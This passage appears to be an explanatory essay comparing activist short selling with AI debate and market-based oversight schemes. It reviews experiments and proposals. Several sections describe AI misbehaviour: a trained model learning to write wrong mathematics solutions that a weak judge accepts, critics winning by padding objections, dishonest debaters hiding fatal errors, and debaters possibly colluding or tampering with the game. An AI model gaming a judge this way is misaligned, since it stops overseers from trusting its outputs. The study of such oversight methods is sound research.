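The judge checks that the halves add up and that 15 is 3 × 5, but she never counts the primes. With a billion numbers, the dispute would take 30 splits instead of four, and she would still test only one number at the end. If the claimant's first answer is right, the critic has no false half to pick.

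The judge sees only one line of argument out of a huge number of possible ones. She can rely on it because a critic with a better line would have used it. In a debate with one claim x and one objection y, the claimant should win if

there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

where H is 1 if the judge, after seeing question q, the claim and the objection, sides with the claimant. Without a critic, the claimant needs only an x that convinces the judge. Each further reply adds another layer to the formula. With enough replies, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy.

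The dispute over Lernout & Hauspie narrowed in much the same way, from soaring sales in Korea to a list of customers and then to a single customer whom a reporter could ask. The company had helped its critics by naming customers. Wirecard's critics needed leaked documents before they could narrow their dispute this way.

A judge can also end a debate too early. In another of the 2018 examples, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first system then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge changes her mind with each move, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing left to add. A short seller who buys back her shares within an hour of publishing her claims is rewarded after the first move, before the company has replied.

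### Element by element

| | Short selling | Debate between AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the claim? | The company, in accounts it has to publish | One system, in answer to a question |
| Who attacks it? | Any short seller who expects to profit, or nobody | Another system, often a copy of the first |
| What can the claimant see? | All its own records | The question and any source material |
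| What can the critic see? | Filings, customers, former employees and leaks | Usually the same as the claimant |
| What can the judge see? | The report, the company's reply and the share price | The exchange, and sometimes the source material |
| Must the claimant answer? | No | Yes, or it will probably lose |
| Who judges? | Investors, and sometimes a regulator or court | A person or a weaker model |
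| Who gets paid, and when? | The short seller, when she buys back the shares for less | The winner gets a training reward when the judge decides |
| What does a failed attack cost? | The short seller's money, and perhaps a lawsuit | A lower reward |
| What finally settles the truth? | Sometimes a bankruptcy or a restatement | Nothing, unless somebody already knows the answer |

A company can refuse to answer questions. Analysts admitted they couldn't understand Enron's profits and still recommended its shares. But in the counting game, a claimant that refuses to split its total loses. Debate can therefore test the premise about lying under fairer conditions than the stock market, where Wirecard kept its story going for years with denials and lawsuits.

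A short seller chooses her target and risks money on it, so her attack is itself some evidence against the company's claims. An AI system that has to attack every claim provides no such evidence by attacking, so the judge has only its arguments to go on. But the system also examines claims that nobody would profit from attacking, as an auditor does.

The market both judges short sellers and determines their pay, through the price at which they have to buy back shares. Rocker's fund was right about Lernout & Hauspie too early and had to buy back shares at a loss, a risk that AI debaters don't face. But investors who judge badly lose their own savings, while a judge in a debate may have little at stake.

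The most serious difference is that nothing corrects the judge's verdict in debate. Suppose a critic can persuade a judge to reject a true claim 30% of the time. A short seller's chance of persuading investors to do the same falls once the company has had time to refute her. In debate the chance stays at 30%, because the critic's reward depends on the judge's verdict. Training then reinforces whatever worked, so the chance may rise.

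### Two experiments from 2024

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a language model with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge couldn't read the story, but a tool showed whether each quotation was genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

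| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question and two possible answers | 48% | 60% |
| The same plus one adviser | 54% | 78% |
| The same plus a debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | About 89%, from an earlier study |

Judges would be right 50% of the time by guessing. When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several arguments each time, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. Greater persuasiveness helped both sides of a debate, but it helped the side with the right answer more.

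These judges lacked information, though, and the debaters could quote it to them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps a judge who has all the information but is less capable. They used model judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and images. The judges did better with debate than with the single adviser on all nine, but this is a weak comparison because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the judge couldn't see the source text, but it made little or no difference when nothing was hidden.

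Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. The judge then believed the adviser equally often when its answer was right and when it was wrong. With an opponent arguing against the adviser, the judge accepted wrong answers much less often, but also accepted right answers slightly less often.

### Human judges with strong opinions

Investors usually have an opinion about a company before they read a short report. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study of claims about Covid-19, also used judges who already held views, either mainstream or sceptical. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

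In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about ten scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well. Some judged a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which argued in turns of at most 100 words. These judges gave the right answer 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Others talked to a single adviser instead, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is large, but the judges started out worse than guessing and were still wrong 42.4% of the time afterwards.

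After the debate, some judges answered a question on a related point to test whether they had learned anything general. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues see this as a benefit that carries over, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Groups of people did best when more confident members' votes counted for more, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

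Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, from 85.3% to 78.9%. In panels of similar judges, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to give in to the others than a lone judge with a wrong answer. The opposite was true in mixed panels.

### When a critic is worth having

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used stronger models and a format closer to short selling. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. The scoring gave equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approved everything would do badly.

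The experiment covered five pairs of models. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro arguing and Gemini 3 Flash judging, and by about 16 with Claude Opus 4.6 arguing and Opus 4.5 judging. For a third pair, the gain was 14 points with one set of instructions and 7 with another. For the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge working without a critic had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. With a critic, it had done so in 16% to 31%, and it summarised the argument instead of looking at the solution. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Investors make a similar mistake when they react to a short report without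 calling the customer.

Most of the gain came from judges no longer accepting wrong solutions. The critic's first statement produced all of the gain, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. This is convenient for anyone who wants a quick check, but it is a bad sign for the 2018 theory, which depends on narrowing the disagreement over many rounds.

Letting the critic choose its side may also make its support more meaningful. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured models' beliefs on questions without an agreed answer, then let them pick a position, and found that they argued more persuasively for what they believed.

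### Training models to debate

In all these experiments, researchers only told already trained models to debate. The 2018 proposal was to train models by rewarding them for winning, which could lead to reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker, unchanging model that could solve only about two thirds of the problems. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure results.

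When the judge alone decided the reward, the trained model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Training a critic at the same time kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. The model solved 74.7% of new problems at its best, compared with 72.6% without the critic. A version trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

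The gain of two percentage points is small, and the researchers think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without the right answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so she won't know when to stop training. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, the model fooled it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs, its objections grew longer until it won almost every time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, and they think critics will fool the judge unless they are restrained. The limit also stops a critic from properly explaining a complicated objection. They describe a similar experiment in which Wells and co-authors found that training with a critic improved accuracy, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

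### An argument with an error nobody can find

In the counting game, the critic has to know which half is wrong, which is easy with 16 numbers. But when Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal mistake that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* and had no fix for it.

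Suppose a company's profit is the sum of its estimates for 1,000 long contracts, and one estimate is so inflated that it turns a loss into a profit. The critic can see that the total is implausible but not which estimate is false. If it picks one at random, it has a 0.1% chance of being right, so it will almost certainly attack a sound estimate and the judge will side with the company. She can't solve this by rejecting every claim she can't follow, because an honest company with 1,000 sound contracts would lose too.

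The 2018 proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest one could always find the mistake. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that an honest debater with limited computing power can expect to win even against a stronger opponent, provided it can write out its reasoning in steps that a person can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written version may be far too long for any system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. The debaters then have to break the question into parts and argue about only a few of them, and a dishonest claimant can choose the parts so that nobody can tell which one is false.

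*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the critic estimate how likely each part of a claim is to be true, instead of finding the false part. The claimant still breaks its claim into parts, and it can argue that the critic's estimates are too high or too low. In the example, the critic might give each of the 1,000 contracts a 99.9% chance of being sound. If even the claimant can't tell which one is false, it can't show that any estimate is wrong. But if the doubts are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are sound is only 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the judge shouldn't accept the total.

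An honest claim with 1,000 parts would also fall to 37% if the critic had a slight doubt about each. The proof therefore assumes that honest arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. An argument is stable when, for instance, many independent pieces of evidence support one point, but not when it is a long chain in which every step has to hold. It is an open question how many of the answers people will want from AI systems have stable arguments behind them.

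Jim Chanos based his bet against Enron on the company's low overall return, not on the deals that hid its losses. A short seller can bet against a company without finding the false entry in its accounts, whereas a critic in ordinary debate has to find the specific flaw in an argument.

### What short sellers' experience suggests

Judges may favour the established party, as BaFin did when it banned new bets against Wirecard. The judges that Elasky and colleagues tested also tended to accept what the first system told them, and hearing it defend itself made them more likely to accept it. But the judge in the training experiment favoured the critic so strongly that the critic won almost every time. Anyone who runs a debate therefore needs to measure how often the judge accepts wrong claims and how often it rejects true ones.

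Short sellers are rewarded for persuading people, as Andrew Left's fast trades showed, and so are AI debaters. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about detective stories with known culprits, in which one debater used one of four rhetorical tricks: repeating its opening impression, reasoning fallaciously, using jargon or writing more. Among 369 human judges, the tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The judges earned 50 cents extra for a right answer.

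Liu and colleagues used only tricks that had already swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect. But a model trained to win would look for the tricks that work. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but in their debates both sides had the same advantage and the judge could verify quotations, while in Liu's debates only one side used the trick.

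Critics need protection, whether they are software or people. An AI critic cannot be sued, but whoever runs the debate can weaken its instructions, retrain it to object less, or ignore it. People who look for faults in AI systems are more exposed. Several AI companies pay outsiders to find faults through bug bounties, the closest thing the industry has to short selling. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists programmes at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It criticises some schemes for admitting only invited researchers, and many for covering mainly security faults and not problems such as bias or misinformation.

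*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) notes, in its review of earlier research, that a company running its own bounty has a conflict of interest. The company decides what counts as a fault, what to pay for it and whether to fix it, so a bounty hunter depends on the company under review much as an auditor does.

Hedge funds have also paid for short reports without readers knowing. Two copies of a model have no use for money, but they might still cooperate against the judge. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the two could then tell the same lie. If one side can win only when the other loses, they have no reason to do this, but a strong enough system might tamper with the game so that both sides win every time.

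Nobody knows how often short sellers are wrong, so designers of AI debate can't use their record to estimate how many true claims a critic would discredit. In the famous cases, the decisive evidence tended to come from outside the argument, such as a phone call to Seoul or Pav Gill's documents from Singapore, whereas in most debate experiments neither side can gather new evidence. A short seller publishes at most a few reports a year, while a model in training can take part in thousands of debates, which gives it far more practice at both finding faults and fooling judges.

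### Rules that a stock market lacks

A designer of AI debates can address much of this by changing the rules. The counting game already requires the claimant to break its claim into smaller parts. In self-play, both sides are equally strong and have the same information, unlike Lernout & Hauspie and its critics.

Irving and colleagues tested how much it helps a judge if a lying debater must commit to its claim at the start. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and together revealed six of its pixels to a third program, the judge, which saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of digits. When one program argued honestly and the other lied, the judge was right 74.4% of the time if the liar could adapt its story to the pixels, and 88.9% if it had to announce a false digit at the start. The programs couldn't lie about the pixels themselves. A company can change its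 story more easily than the programs could, as Wirecard did about where its missing money was.

They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal calculations. The opponent could then easily discover deliberate lies, though it might still struggle to prove them to the judge. Short sellers have no comparable access to a chief executive's thoughts.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes rules for markets in which AI agents trade with one another, including complete records of what each agent did, automatic reputation scores and emergency stops. Most stock exchanges can already halt trading, but none can read every message a trader has sent.

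Each debate rule counters a trick that somebody has already thought of, and a rule can also do harm, as the word limit on critics did. The company that wants to sell the system may also design the debate, in which case it writes the rules, chooses the judge and benefits from a favourable verdict.

She can partly make up for the lack of a bankruptcy by mixing in questions whose answers she knows, or by paying experts to re-check a random sample of verdicts, as the researchers did with pollution audits in Gujarat. Both would show how often the judge is wrong on questions that somebody can answer. The judge may do worse on questions that nobody can answer, which are the reason for having a debate.

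### Markets as a way of supervising AI

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes replacing the debate with something closer to trading. One model predicts what a person will end up thinking about a question. A second model is rewarded for showing her something that leads her to a very different view from the one predicted.

Suppose the first model predicts that the judge will end up 80% confident that a company's accounts are honest. The second model shows her a customer's denial, and her confidence drops to 30%. The second model earns a reward for the difference, and the first learns to predict 30% in such cases. If there is a good answer to the denial, the second model can earn another reward by showing her that. Training continues until nothing the second model can show her moves her confidence far from the prediction, which then serves as the system's answer.

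The second model is much like an activist short seller, since it profits by revealing something the current price leaves out. But it can profit whether the price rises or falls, and it pays no borrow fee. The price is still only what a person believes, so it would continue to reflect any lie she never detects.

*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) tried a full version with language models, and describes earlier work as mostly a toy. Each trade earns its own reward, which is meant to give the model less reason to plan a long deception. The paper lists protection against false claims and reward gaming among the remaining problems.

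*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models bet an invented currency on whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. The test was small, with nine runs per condition, and the models overspent in some runs. Hardly anything in the instructions suggested that losing the currency would matter to the models, whereas a short seller who is wrong loses real money.

Other proposals address the difficulty of selling information. A buyer can't tell what research is worth until she has read it, and then she no longer needs to buy it. This is partly why activist short sellers publish their reports for free and make money from their short positions. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) builds on an earlier design in which an AI agent reads the information and decides for the buyer whether to purchase it. The paper turns this design into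 a way of training systems to supply useful information when nobody knows the right answer, and extends Hubinger's idea to questions without a yes or no answer.

*The Market Is the Reward* (2026) takes up an old objection to rewarding traders for information. Someone who trades on news the day before its release tells the world almost nothing, but may earn at least as much as someone who uncovers a hidden fraud. The paper recommends paying for what a piece of evidence adds to what others have already contributed, minus its cost. That is hard to work out even in hindsight. A fair reward for Hindenburg's report on Super Micro, for instance, would depend on whether the auditor would have resigned without it.
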